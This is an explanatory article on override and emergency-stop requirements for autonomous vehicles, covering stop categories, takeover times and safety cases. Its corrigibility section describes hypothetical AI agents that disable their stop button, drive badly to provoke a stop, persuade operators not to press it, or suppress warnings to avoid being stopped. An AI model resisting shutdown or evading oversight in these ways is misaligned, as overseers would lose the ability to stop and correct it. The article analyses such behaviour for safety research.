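# Human override and emergency stop requirements for autonomous vehicles, civilian and military

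## What it means to override or stop an autonomous vehicle

An autonomous vehicle is a car, ground robot, aircraft, ship or undersea craft in which software does some or all of the driving, flying or steering. A human override is any action by which a person replaces or cancels what that software is doing. An emergency stop is an override that immediately ends the vehicle's motion or hazardous function without giving control to the person who triggers it. Lawmakers, standards bodies and armed forces all call for some form of override, for vehicles ranging from robotaxis to armed drones. They disagree about who must be able to intervene, how quickly, and what state the vehicle should end up in.

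### The factory emergency stop

Engineers worked out the details of emergency stopping on factory machines. *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets out the requirements for an emergency stop. A single human action must be enough to trigger it. It must be available at all times and in every operating mode, and it must override everything else the machine is doing except other protective functions, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. The machine then stays off until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset may allow a restart but must not start the machine itself. ISO began a periodic review of the standard in October 2025.

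Two further clauses matter a lot for vehicles. Under the first, the person at the button should not have to consider the consequences of pressing it. A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve go into the rollers should press it immediately, and the designer has to make sure that this is always the right thing to do. The second classes the emergency stop as a "complementary protective measure", which may not replace guards and other safeguards, so even in a factory a manufacturer can't justify a dangerous machine by giving it a stop button.

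A companion standard, IEC 60204-1 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, classifies stops by whether and when power is cut. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* describes the three categories. A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the actuators (the motors and cylinders that move the machine), so the machine comes to rest without controlled braking. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine brakes, then cuts it. A category 2 stop also brakes under power, but leaves the power on afterwards. A product manual from the motor maker JVL reprints the standard's requirement that an emergency stop be category 0 or category 1, with the choice based on a risk assessment.

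Both of the permitted categories end with the power off. The assumption underneath is that a machine without power is harmless, which is close to true of a lathe or a conveyor belt. It can fail badly for vehicles:

- A car that loses power at motorway speed keeps rolling, with heavier steering, and may come to rest in a live lane.
- An aircraft that loses power comes down, on whatever happens to be below.
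- A ship that loses power carries on for a long way under its own momentum and then drifts with the wind and current.

A hovering drone can stop and stay in the air only by holding position with its motors powered. This is a category 2 stop, the only category that the factory rules exclude for emergencies.

Machinery rules already account for at least part of this problem. ISO exempts machines from the emergency stop requirement if an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2026) has the same exemption, and specifies that a device is unnecessary if it would not shorten the stopping time or would not allow the special measures that the risk calls for. Its chapter on mobile machinery covers machines such as warehouse trucks and farm robots, but not cars, aircraft and ships, which have their own laws. That chapter exempts the travelling function (movement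 from place to place) from the whole section on stopping, including emergency stops.

A set of braking rules replaces it. The machine must be able to slow, stop and stay put safely at every load, speed and gradient that its maker allows for. Where safety requires it, the driver must have a second, fully independent control for stopping the machine if the main one fails. If the power steering fails, the driver must still be able to steer until the machine stops. This last rule implies that a moving machine needs some of its functions while it is stopping, so cutting everything at once is the wrong way to stop it.

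The clause about not having to consider the consequences is harder to apply to vehicles. Someone who stops a car on a level crossing or in a tunnel needs to have thought about where it will end up. A designer can leave that thinking to the person, which takes time, or let the vehicle pick the spot, in which case it may have to keep driving for a while after the stop command. Either way, the designer has to specify a safe state, which is the condition a vehicle is left in after a stop or failure. The safe state is chosen to carry the least risk available, but that risk can still be substantial.

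### Stop, takeover, deactivation and abort

If a delivery robot is rolling along a pavement towards a stairway that its cameras have missed, a person can intervene in several ways, with quite different results for the robot.

If someone stops the robot, it brakes and stays at the top of the stairs, where it doesn't need a driver. If a remote operator takes over, they steer it around the stairway, and it may not stop at all. A takeover therefore requires much more of the person than a stop does. The operator needs a view of the scene, working controls, and enough understanding of the situation to steer well immediately.

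Deactivation, which people often confuse with stopping, means switching the automation off. A deactivated robot near a flight of steps, for example, might halt if its brakes clamp shut when they lose their signal. If its wheels turn freely instead, it might roll down the steps with nothing controlling it. Whether deactivation is safe depends on what the hardware does by default, or on whether a person already has hold of the controls.

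An abort cancels an attack in progress without stopping the vehicle. Suppose an army mounts a gun on a delivery robot, and the robot begins to engage someone across the street while driving toward a flight of stairs. If the operator aborts, the robot doesn't fire, but it keeps driving toward the stairs. An armed vehicle can therefore need separate overrides for its weapon and its motion. A single button for both could be a mistake, for example on an aircraft, which should keep flying after it breaks off an attack.

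### Who holds the power to intervene

Traditionally, the occupant has held the power to override or stop the vehicle. *A toolbox for automated driving on the STISIM driving simulator* describes how amendments to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty behind many countries' traffic law, allowed drivers to take their hands and feet off the controls provided that they can override the system or switch it off. Accepting either option is reasonable when a driver is ready to take control, but it makes less sense for a passenger in the back seat who can't drive.

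When nobody competent is on board, the power to override or stop the vehicle passes to a remote operator. This person may steer the vehicle (remote driving) or give it advice or permission while it drives itself (remote assistance), for example by allowing it to cross a line to pass a lorry. The European Union defines a narrower role for autonomous mobile machinery. Its "supervisor" may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see its movement and working area, directly or through a camera. Read literally, this means a supervisor who relies on a camera may not stop the machine if the camera fails. Another rule presumably resolves this by requiring that the machine be unable to operate unless the supervisory function is active.

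Police officers and bystanders have no training on the vehicle and no login, so the kind of emergency stop button used in factories suits them best. It is visible and within reach, and people can use it with one action without understanding the machine. Thieves and pranksters could use it just as easily, and they can't be kept off a street as they can be kept out of a factory.

A military commander usually stops an attack by ordering an operator to call it off, so a second person must hear, understand and act on the order.

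Several of these people may want to intervene at once. Under the European Union's rules for machines with more than one control position, using one position must lock out the others, except for stop controls and emergency stops. The exception is sensible because the machine still stops if two people press stop, whereas two people steering the same vehicle are likely to crash it. The Robotic Systems Joint Project Office's *UGV Control Interoperability Profile (IOP)* (2011), a US military guideline on controllers for unmanned ground vehicles, calls for a priority scheme that gives a single user access when different operators compete for one robot. So a regulator can grant the power to stop a vehicle fairly freely, but only one person at a time should be able to take over, and there must be a rule for who that is.

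### In, on and out of the loop

Most public discussion of these matters instead uses the language of the "loop". *Let Me Take Over*, a paper on human control of AI systems, suggests that the word comes from control theory, where a system continuously measures its own state and adjusts itself towards a desired one. A thermostat is the usual example. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) finds the human version of the term in a 1965 review for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. The phrase "on the loop" came later.

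For weapons, Human Rights Watch gave widely used definitions in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. With a human in the loop, a robot selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does both by itself, but an operator oversees it and can override it, much like the "operator-supervised" weapon of US policy. With the human out of the loop, it acts without any human input. Human Rights Watch also counts a weapon as out of the loop in effect if the supervision is too limited to be meaningful.

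Merat and colleagues (2019) define the same terms for driving, based on the state of the driver. A driver in the loop is physically controlling the car and monitoring the situation, while a driver on the loop is only monitoring. A driver who isn't monitoring is out of the loop, even while steering. Monitoring requires understanding how the situation is likely to develop as well as watching it. They treat the three terms as regions on a continuum, since a car that steers itself but pushes back through the wheel keeps its driver partly involved.

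The levels of driving automation rest on yet another basis. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation, and sorts features by the role that the design expects of the human. For overrides, the levels fix who has to be ready:

| Level | Who must be ready to act |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | The driver, who supervises at all times, even when the car is steering and braking |
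| 3 | A "fallback-ready user", who need not watch the road but must take over when asked |
| 4 and 5 | Nobody; the system reaches a "minimal risk condition", the road term for a safe state, by itself |

At Level 3, if the user fails to respond, the car may only be able to stop in its lane. The levels don't specify who is allowed to intervene. A Level 4 taxi, for example, doesn't need anyone ready to take over, but its passenger may still have a stop button.

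These schemes can classify the same person in three different ways. Under the ISO/SAE scheme, someone who reads a text message while using a Level 2 system on the motorway is still the driver, because their expected role has not changed. Under the weapons definition, if applied to cars, the driver is on the loop because they can override the system, unless the proviso about thin supervision applies. Under Merat and colleagues' definition, the driver is clearly out of the loop.

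DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, adds that whether a person is in or on the loop depends on how broadly the loop is defined. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process includes steering and the decision to set the cruise control, but on the loop if it includes only managing speed and following distance. DiNapoli wants the US Defense Department to drop the terms, partly because they set no threshold for how good the human involvement has to be. That criticism seems right for rule-writing, since a company could satisfy a bare requirement for "a human on the loop" with somebody who is half asleep. The terms work as shorthand if a rule also states what the person must be able to see and do.

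### The chain behind every override

A successful override requires six steps. Someone notices the danger, decides to act, and sends a command. The command arrives, the vehicle carries it out, and the resulting state is safe. If any step fails, the override fails.

A requirement that covers only the button addresses one of the six links, and an override needs all six to hold. If each link held a hypothetical 95 times in 100, independently of the rest, all six would hold about 74 times in 100 (0.95 to the sixth power). At 99 in 100 per link, the override would still fail roughly once in 17 attempts. The true success rate could be somewhat better because real failures tend to cluster. For example, an operator who is slow to notice is often also slow to decide.

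An override depends on a person noticing a problem and deciding to intervene, and automation makes people worse at both. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews research on people whose job has been reduced to monitoring automation. These people become complacent and less vigilant, and when the automation goes wrong, they may struggle to understand it or to take back manual control.

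The Robotic Systems Joint Project Office puts the emergency stop on a physical switch under a protective cover to prevent accidental activation, but the cover adds an extra movement in a crisis. The operator's screen must show when the stop is active, and cancelling the stop is a separate action. The switch sends a message to the robot, and that message can get lost, which is of little concern with a button wired directly into a machine.

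The European Union requires remote-controlled machinery to stop automatically if it receives no validation signal within a specified time. This protects against a broken link to the operator, but it also means that any radio dropout can halt the machine wherever it is.

Whether a vehicle carries out an override or stop command depends mostly on the priority its control system gives that command. ISO requires the emergency stop to override all other functions. For autonomous mobile machinery, the European Union also requires the control system to keep performing its own safety functions while a remote supervisor is giving orders, so ordering a machine to move to a safe position does not switch off its protection against running someone over.

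The final step, reaching a safe state, can fail even when every earlier step has worked. The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) described a small robot, the "Searcher", that a soldier would steer by radio or wire through tunnels and up the stairs of ten-storey buildings. It would enter a fail-safe mode if it lost contact with its operator, but it isn't obvious what that mode should do when the robot is halfway up a staircase. Cutting the motors might send the robot tumbling onto the soldiers behind it. Holding position would block the stairs and drain the battery. Backing down would require some ability to reason about terrain, which a robot of this class doesn't have on board.

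## The argument for requiring a human override

A lawmaker who wants to require an override needs a reason for it, because an override costs money, can fail at any of six links, and brings risks of its own. The safety argument for requiring one has five premises:

1. The automation will sometimes fail in ways that its designers did not foresee.
2. A person can recognise some of these failures.
3. The vehicle will obey the person's command.
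4. The outcome is usually better than it would have been without the intervention.
5. The override adds less risk than it removes.

The first four premises show only that an override sometimes helps. The argument also depends on the fifth, which gets harder to defend as vehicles improve.

### Failures that nobody foresaw

Koopman, Kane and Black point out in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (2019) that a system that passes all its tests is free only of the bugs those tests can find. Driving millions of test miles doesn't fully solve this, because the statistics used to infer safety from mileage assume that failures are random and independent, and some software failures are neither. If a software version misreads a certain kind of junction, every vehicle running that version is likely to misread it.

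Early robotaxi services had failures of this sort. *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), given to the US Congress, describes robotaxis that ran over fire hoses, dragged power lines and blocked emergency vehicles.

A manufacturer could object that designers can list such situations in advance, but designers can't learn from a list what the software will do in them. For example, the *Standard for Safety Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL 4600), from the standards organisation UL (2023), lists a fire scene with hoses, falling debris, and injured people calling for rides.

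A better objection is that nobody can design a remedy for a failure nobody foresaw. This is a problem for specialised remedies, but much less of one for a stop button, which works the same way whatever has gone wrong.

### What a person can recognise

People and software tend to miss different things, so even an inattentive person may catch some failures that the software's own checks miss. For example, a passenger who sees a police officer waving cars away from a flooded underpass can tell that the car shouldn't enter it, even without knowing how the car works.

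*Lessons Lost*, a review of failure-detection research published by the US research organisation MITRE, describes a 1976 analysis by Curry and Gai that splits the response to a failure into three steps, in which the operator detects that something is wrong, identifies what it is, and corrects it. An operator who misunderstands how the system works can make errors at any step, and poor information causes further errors. The passenger at the underpass only has to detect that something is wrong, provided that the car has a stop button and stopping is the right response.

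*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic objection, arguing that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. Designers commonly left the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, which are the hardest part of the job.

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Consideration for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, set out conditions for human supervision that a test programme can check. They ask developers to show that the supervisor is alert, responds in time and handles failures adequately, and that the failures are of a kind and frequency that a person can supervise. Frequency matters because a supervisor who stays alert when a car fails every few minutes may not do so when it fails once a month.

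None of this refutes the premise, which is only that people catch some failures. It does mean that a regulator has to estimate the share they catch from measurements of human reaction and vigilance, rather than assume a figure.

### Why the stop should bypass the driving software

Suppose a delivery van's software freezes at 50 km/h with the motor still driving the wheels. If the stop button works by sending a message to that same software, pressing it does nothing. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables both a system and its backup.

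A backup can be much less reliable when a single fault can disable both it and the system it backs up. Consider a hypothetical stop channel that, on its own, fails once in 1,000 uses. If one software failure in twenty also disables the channel, the stop fails in about 51 of every 1,000 software failures, or about fifty times as often. A more reliable button would hardly help, because nearly all of the 51 come from the shared cause.

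The remedy is to give the stop its own wiring and power supply, and a simple controller that can apply the brakes and cut the motor without going through the driving software. The designers also have to make sure the stop stays independent when one company installs its automation in another company's vehicle. In March 2018 a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, recounts that the car was a modified Volvo whose own safety features were off whenever Uber's software was driving. Had this second braking channel been on, the car would probably have stopped before hitting her.

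A simple controller that is fully independent of the driving software makes crude stops, because pulling over to a hard shoulder takes perception and steering, which normally run on that software. One solution is to stop in two stages. The driving software gets a second or two to begin a controlled stop, while the separate controller checks the wheel speed with its own sensor. If the vehicle isn't slowing, the controller brakes it in a straight line. The vehicle might then stop in a live lane, but no better stop is possible when the driving software has frozen.

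### When a machine would accept being switched off

Separate wiring lets people stop a vehicle when its software has broken. AI researchers have also studied the threat from software that works well but has an incentive to keep people from stopping it.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. The paper considers how many points a shutdown should earn an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected score. Choosing that number is awkward. In a hypothetical example, finishing a delivery scores 10, and there is an even chance that someone will press stop.

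- If a stop scores 4, leaving the button alone is worth 7 on average. Disabling the button at a cost of 1 guarantees 9, so the agent disables it.
- If a stop scores 16, leaving the button alone is worth 13. Driving badly enough to make someone press it is worth 16, so the agent drives badly.
- If a stop scores 10, neither trick gains anything.

Soares and colleagues prove general versions of the first two results. The balanced score avoids both, but it leaves the agent indifferent to the button, with no reason to repair it if it breaks. Under their definition, a corrigible agent must tend to repair or at least report broken safety measures, and they describe the overall problem as "wide-open". Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, defends giving an AI system the goal of shutting down, and argues that the incentive to manipulate people into pressing the button is less serious than it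 looks. Such a system would press its own button if it could reach it, so it would be unsuitable for driving a taxi.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to benefit a person but has only an uncertain estimate of what the person wants. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and let the person allow it or switch the robot off.

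Suppose the robot estimates a 90% chance that the action is worth +1 to the person and a 10% chance that it is worth −5. Acting immediately is worth 0.4 on average. Deferring to a person who always chooses correctly is worth 0.9, because the person blocks the action when it would do harm. If the person chooses wrongly 20% of the time, deferring is worth 0.62, which is still better than acting immediately. If the person chooses wrongly 40% of the time, deferring is worth only 0.34, so the robot does better by acting immediately.

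Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never the worse choice. A robot that is certain of its objective, however, should defer only to someone who never makes a mistake. If the robot's estimate follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that its gain from deferring is

gain = σ² × R − |μ| × C

where R measures how closely the person's choices track the real value of the action, and C is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot gains from deferring when it is very unsure and the person is a good judge. Their example of the opposite case is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a terrible judge of driving, so they think it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

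How much of this applies to vehicles depends on what the software can do. Soares and colleagues note that it is easy to make simple agents shut down at the press of a button, and that problems arise only when an agent can consider options such as disabling the shutdown code or talking people out of pressing the button. Software that controls only the steering, motor and brakes cannot disable a separately wired stop, but a general-purpose AI agent with access to the vehicle's code and a voice link to its operator might be able to disable the stop or persuade the operator not to use it.

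A milder version of this problem could affect ordinary driving software that learns from its own trips. If the training process counts every trip stopped by a human as a failure, the software could learn to avoid being stopped, such as by raising fewer warnings. To prevent this, the training process would need to treat a stop as information about the driving or leave it out of the score.

### Whether intervening makes things better

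A machine can obey a person's command perfectly and still produce a worse result than if nobody had intervened. Elish describes such a case at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open, cooling water drained away, and auxiliary pumps started automatically, as the designers intended. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, so the operators inferred from other instruments that there was too much water. They shut the pumps off, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

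Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009 after its pilots took over from the autopilot and lost control. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, causing the autopilot to disconnect and the flight computer to turn off its stall protection. Recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose, but one pilot raised it. At one point two pilots were pushing their controls in opposite directions, and neither could feel what the other was doing. The stall became so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning, which then came back each time a pilot lowered the nose. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

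A defender of overrides can fairly reply that these cases come from accident files, which rarely include successful interventions. When a safety driver brakes in time, there is no crash to investigate. Regulators therefore can't judge from famous disasters how often intervention helps. For that, they need records of ordinary operation, including near misses.

The two disasters show which kinds of intervention are risky. The operators and the pilots had to work out what was wrong from misleading instruments and then choose among several responses. A person taking over a vehicle may have to do the same, whereas a stop triggers a response that the designer has already chosen and can test beforehand. A stop satisfies this premise, even when a confused person presses the button, if stopping is better than carrying on in nearly all the situations where people are likely to press it. That is plausible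 on a city street at low speed but false for an aeroplane in flight.

### Weighing the benefit against the cost

An override can satisfy the first four premises and still do more harm than good, because people will also use it when nothing is wrong. The benefit and the cost over a given period, such as a million trips, are:

benefit = failures × share caught × harm avoided per catch

cost = wrong or malicious interventions × harm caused by each

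"Caught" here means that the person noticed the failure and the override worked, so the share already accounts for cases where any step went wrong. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a more general test of this type for deciding whether a human or a machine should detect failures. The test uses the miss and false-alarm rates of each, the losses from wrong decisions and benefits of right ones, and the prior probability of a failure.

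The numbers below are purely illustrative. One unit of harm is the harm from an average failure that nobody catches.

| Case | Failures | Share caught | Harm avoided | Benefit | Wrong interventions | Harm from each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early vehicle | 10 | 30% | 1 | 3.0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reliable vehicle, same override | 1 | 30% | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reliable vehicle, gentle stop | 1 | 30% | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
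| Reliable vehicle, takeover | 1 | 10% | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For the early vehicle, the override prevents six times as much harm as it causes. Once the vehicle has improved tenfold, the same override causes more harm than it prevents. With these figures, the override breaks even at about 1.7 failures.

The harm from wrong interventions doesn't fall as vehicles fail less often, because most wrong interventions have nothing to do with vehicle failures. A nervous or drunk passenger can press the stop button during a good manoeuvre. Someone who breaks into the command link, or a crew member who means harm, can misuse the override however well the vehicle drives.

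Supervisors may also catch a smaller share of failures as the vehicle improves, which would weaken the case for the override. Koopman and Osyk warn that a safety argument has to judge supervisors by how they perform against the failures the vehicle actually produces. If the share in the example dropped from 30% to 10%, the break-even point would rise from 1.7 failures to 5.

Very reliable vehicles may still warrant overrides, because designers can reduce the harm a mistaken press does. In the third row of the table, the vehicle brakes gently and pulls over, so a mistaken press does a fifth of the damage and the override passes again. It is harder to make a takeover safe enough to pass. Fewer people can carry one out, so the share caught is lower, and a wrong takeover puts an unready person in charge of a moving vehicle. Requiring a stop button in a robotaxi might therefore be justified even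 where requiring a steering wheel is not.

At launch, the developer doesn't know the failure rate because the vehicle has driven only a small fraction of the distance it will eventually drive. It makes sense to keep the override until data show that failures are rare, and a rule could specify what data is required. The test also relies on averages, which don't account for the possibility that a faulty software update could make thousands of vehicles fail at once. Passengers would be slow to stop them one by one, so the company would need a way to ground the whole fleet. This could be worth having even if it is used once in ten years, as long as the company protects it well against attackers.

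A vehicle that passes the test may still be unacceptable. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman regards a net reduction in statistical harm as only the starting point. An override that protects passengers by stopping their car in front of a motorcyclist could reduce total harm, but the motorcyclist would have reason to object.

### The separate argument from accountability

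Some people would want an override even in a vehicle that failed the benefit-and-cost test. They believe that a person should have to answer for injuries a machine causes, and that nobody can fairly answer for a machine they had no power to stop. Elish partly agrees, because holding a machine to account does little for justice. US aviation rules already make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation, and courts have consistently upheld this.

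Elish objects that the person with the override often gets the blame but has very little control. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb blame and protect the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. After the Tempe crash, the police chief told a reporter that Uber would likely not be at fault, and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that automatic braking was off, neither of which the safety driver controlled.

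Certification rules can create the same effect. According to Elish, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take control. If the handover then goes badly, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed under those rules.

One reply is that the company can be held accountable instead of the person with the override. Elish gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The technicians could not see the fault, and patients and their families sued the manufacturer. A law on autonomous vehicles could hold the company responsible for the driving, and the person with the override responsible only for misusing it or for failing to act when they had the time, the information and a working control.

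Under that approach, the accountability argument is a good reason to name a responsible company and record who did what. It is a much weaker reason to require an override, because an override that a person can't use in time makes them easier to blame without making anyone safer.

### How an override enters a safety case

A developer has to support the five premises with evidence, usually in a safety case. UL 4600 defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) describes how to build one. The developer starts with a broad claim, such as that the vehicle is safe enough for the roads it will use, and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Many developers diagram the result in Goal Structuring Notation,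 which has separate symbols for claims, reasoning and evidence.

Safety cases are becoming a legal requirement. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules are expected to enter into force in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers must use a safety case to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, show that the drafts relied more on safety cases and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests. Manufacturers therefore have some freedom over the form of an override, but they have to defend their choice.

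For a robotaxi with a passenger stop button, the top claim might be that the vehicle reaches a safe state when a passenger presses stop, and that having the button reduces overall risk. A developer could divide this claim as follows.

| Smaller claim | Evidence before launch | Sign in service that the claim may be false |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers notice some failures and can find the button | Trials with untrained passengers facing staged failures | Crashes in which a passenger saw the danger but didn't press |
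| The stop works when the driving software has failed | Tests that deliberately freeze the software; a search for shared power, wiring and processors | Failed self-checks of the stop circuit |
| The vehicle stops somewhere acceptable | Simulation and track tests across speeds, gradients and road types | Stops in live lanes; near misses after a stop |
| Wrong presses do less harm than right presses prevent | Counts of both from supervised pilot services | A rising rate of needless presses, or injuries after them |

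The last column holds what UL 4600 calls safety performance indicators. Wagner and Carlan distinguish them from evidence, which a developer gathers mostly before an assessment to show that a claim is true. The developer uses indicators to detect when the claim might be false. An indicator can be an early sign, such as a faulty sensor, or a direct measure of harm, such as a crash. If an indicator shows that part of the case has failed, Wagner and Carlan would have the developer fix that part, and possibly ground the fleet while finding the cause.

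UL 4600 covers only part of the table. It assumes that the vehicle normally operates without human supervision, and it allows no safety credit for human drivers, supervisors or remote operators. In one of its examples, a vehicle hands control to a qualified driver after a ten-second warning. The standard covers whether the vehicle gives the full ten seconds and whether a defect leaves the driver's brake pedal disabled. It does not cover whether ten seconds is long enough or whether the driver is fit to drive. A developer who claims that people will use an override well therefore has to support that claim outside UL 4600, for example with the three conditions that Koopman and Osyk set for test supervisors.

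The standard does show how a developer can argue that an imperfect stop is acceptable. In another of its examples, a developer has excluded snow from the conditions in which its vehicle may operate, but snow falls unexpectedly during a trip. The developer argues that the vehicle can end the trip by stopping in its lane, and presents evidence that snow is rare enough in that location to make the added risk from in-lane stops acceptable. The developer would need a new argument before moving the service to a snowier city, even if the vehicle and its stop function stayed the same.

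## Whether a person can act in time

Ten seconds' warning is enough only if the driver can do everything necessary in ten seconds. Every override faces the same test:

time until harm > noticing + deciding + transmission + vehicle response

This comparison is the override's time budget. If the right-hand side is larger, the override comes too late, however sound the person's judgement.

Transmission takes almost no time when the driver's foot is on the brake pedal. Remote operation adds two delays, because the picture has to reach the operator before the command can go back to the vehicle. Commands to an undersea vehicle travel as sound through water and can take several seconds to arrive.

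### A car and a missile

A car travelling at 13 metres per second (47 km/h) will reach a hazard 30 metres ahead in 2.3 seconds. If it brakes at a firm 7 m/s², it needs 12 metres to stop, so braking must begin within the first 18 metres. That gives the driver about 1.4 seconds to notice the hazard, decide to brake and get a foot on the pedal. (For a car at speed v that brakes at rate a, with a hazard at distance d, the time available is d/v − v/2a.) On a wet road where the car manages only 4 m/s², the driver has 0.7 seconds. If a remote operator is driving, and the video and the command each take a hypothetical 0.2 seconds to arrive, the operator has 0.4 seconds less.

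A missile flying at 300 metres per second arrives 33 seconds after a radar detects it 10 kilometres away. Suppose the defenders' interceptor averages 900 metres per second and has to hit the missile at least 2 kilometres out. The missile reaches that distance after 26.7 seconds and the interceptor takes 2.2 seconds to get there, so the crew has about 24 seconds to spot the track, work out whether it could be a friendly aircraft, perhaps consult a headquarters, and give the order. If four missiles arrive together, the crew has about 6 seconds for each. If the radar first detects a single missile at 3 kilometres, the crew has about one second.

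Bainbridge argued in 1983 that a failure that unfolds within a few seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response, however expensive. If engineers can't supply one and the consequences would be unacceptable, she argued, nobody should build the plant. Operators can sometimes gain time in slower failures by using responses they have practised until they no longer have to think, but that takes frequent sessions on a realistic simulator. By her standard, the hazard at 30 metres needs automatic braking. A well-drilled crew might handle the missile at 10 kilometres but not the one at 3.

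### How quickly drivers take over

In most takeover experiments, people in a driving simulator do another task while the simulated car drives itself, until an alarm sounds. The takeover time runs from the alarm, or from the moment a hazard appears, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 such studies with 4,556 participants. The mean of the 520 average times they collected from different groups and conditions was 2.72 seconds.

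The individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, so conditions matter a great deal. An asterisk marks comparisons based on five or fewer studies.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, against not doing so | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, against staying alert* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic, against an empty road* | +0.49 s |
| Second takeover, against the first | −1.00 s |
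| Audible or vibrating alarm, against a purely visual one* | −1.41 s |
| Long time available, against a short one | +1.35 s |

The last row makes it hard to give a single takeover time. Drivers take longer when they have more time available, and the slowest average in the collection came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. A measured takeover time therefore reflects partly how fast drivers can respond and partly how urgent they think the situation is.

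In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) deliberately tested takeovers without an emergency. They had 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitor the system, then asked them to take back control. Drivers took longer than the published literature had suggested, and those who were reading were slower and varied more in their times. The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) gives the range as 1.9 to 25.7 seconds at a simulated 70 mph. The researchers advised designing for that range, not just the average.

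That advice matters because a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest to take over, as Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) stress in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles. In one experiment they cite, young drivers who were reading in light traffic took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79. If those times follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for skewed data, about one driver in 20 would need more than 7 seconds and one in 100 more than 9.6. Martens and Zhang (2020), who both worked on the 129-study analysis, likewise warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that it averages over individuals, while collisions come from the outliers.

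The average takeover time is 2.72 seconds, and many drivers need longer, although *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes that figure as the generally accepted minimum for a safe takeover. When the paper tested two real cars in situations their steering systems could not handle, they warned the driver only 0.47 and 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane. Even the fastest group's average takeover time in the 129 studies was longer than that.

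Only five of those 129 studies used a real car, so the numbers may not apply well to actual roads. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers in four manufacturers' vehicles, averaging 1.14 seconds overall. That figure may understate how long ordinary drivers would take, because the people in those cars were presumably test drivers who were already watching the road.

### Touching the controls and understanding the road

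A driver can grab the wheel before knowing what to do. Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath (2017), in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, measured how long each takes. They put 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a driving simulator, where the car drove itself at 120 km/h along a simulated German motorway. Some participants watched the road, some read articles on a tablet, and some played Tetris, which the researchers picked because it is hard to put down. An alarm then signalled them to take over.

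After a highly distracting drive, 90% of drivers had looked at the road within 3 to 4 seconds, had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals within 6 to 7, and had switched off the automation within 7 to 8. The same share took 12 to 15 seconds to check a mirror and the speedometer. On these figures, a slow driver could steer for 4 to 8 seconds, or roughly 130 to 270 metres, before looking at what was alongside. A mirror check is also only a rough sign of understanding, since people can look without taking anything in.

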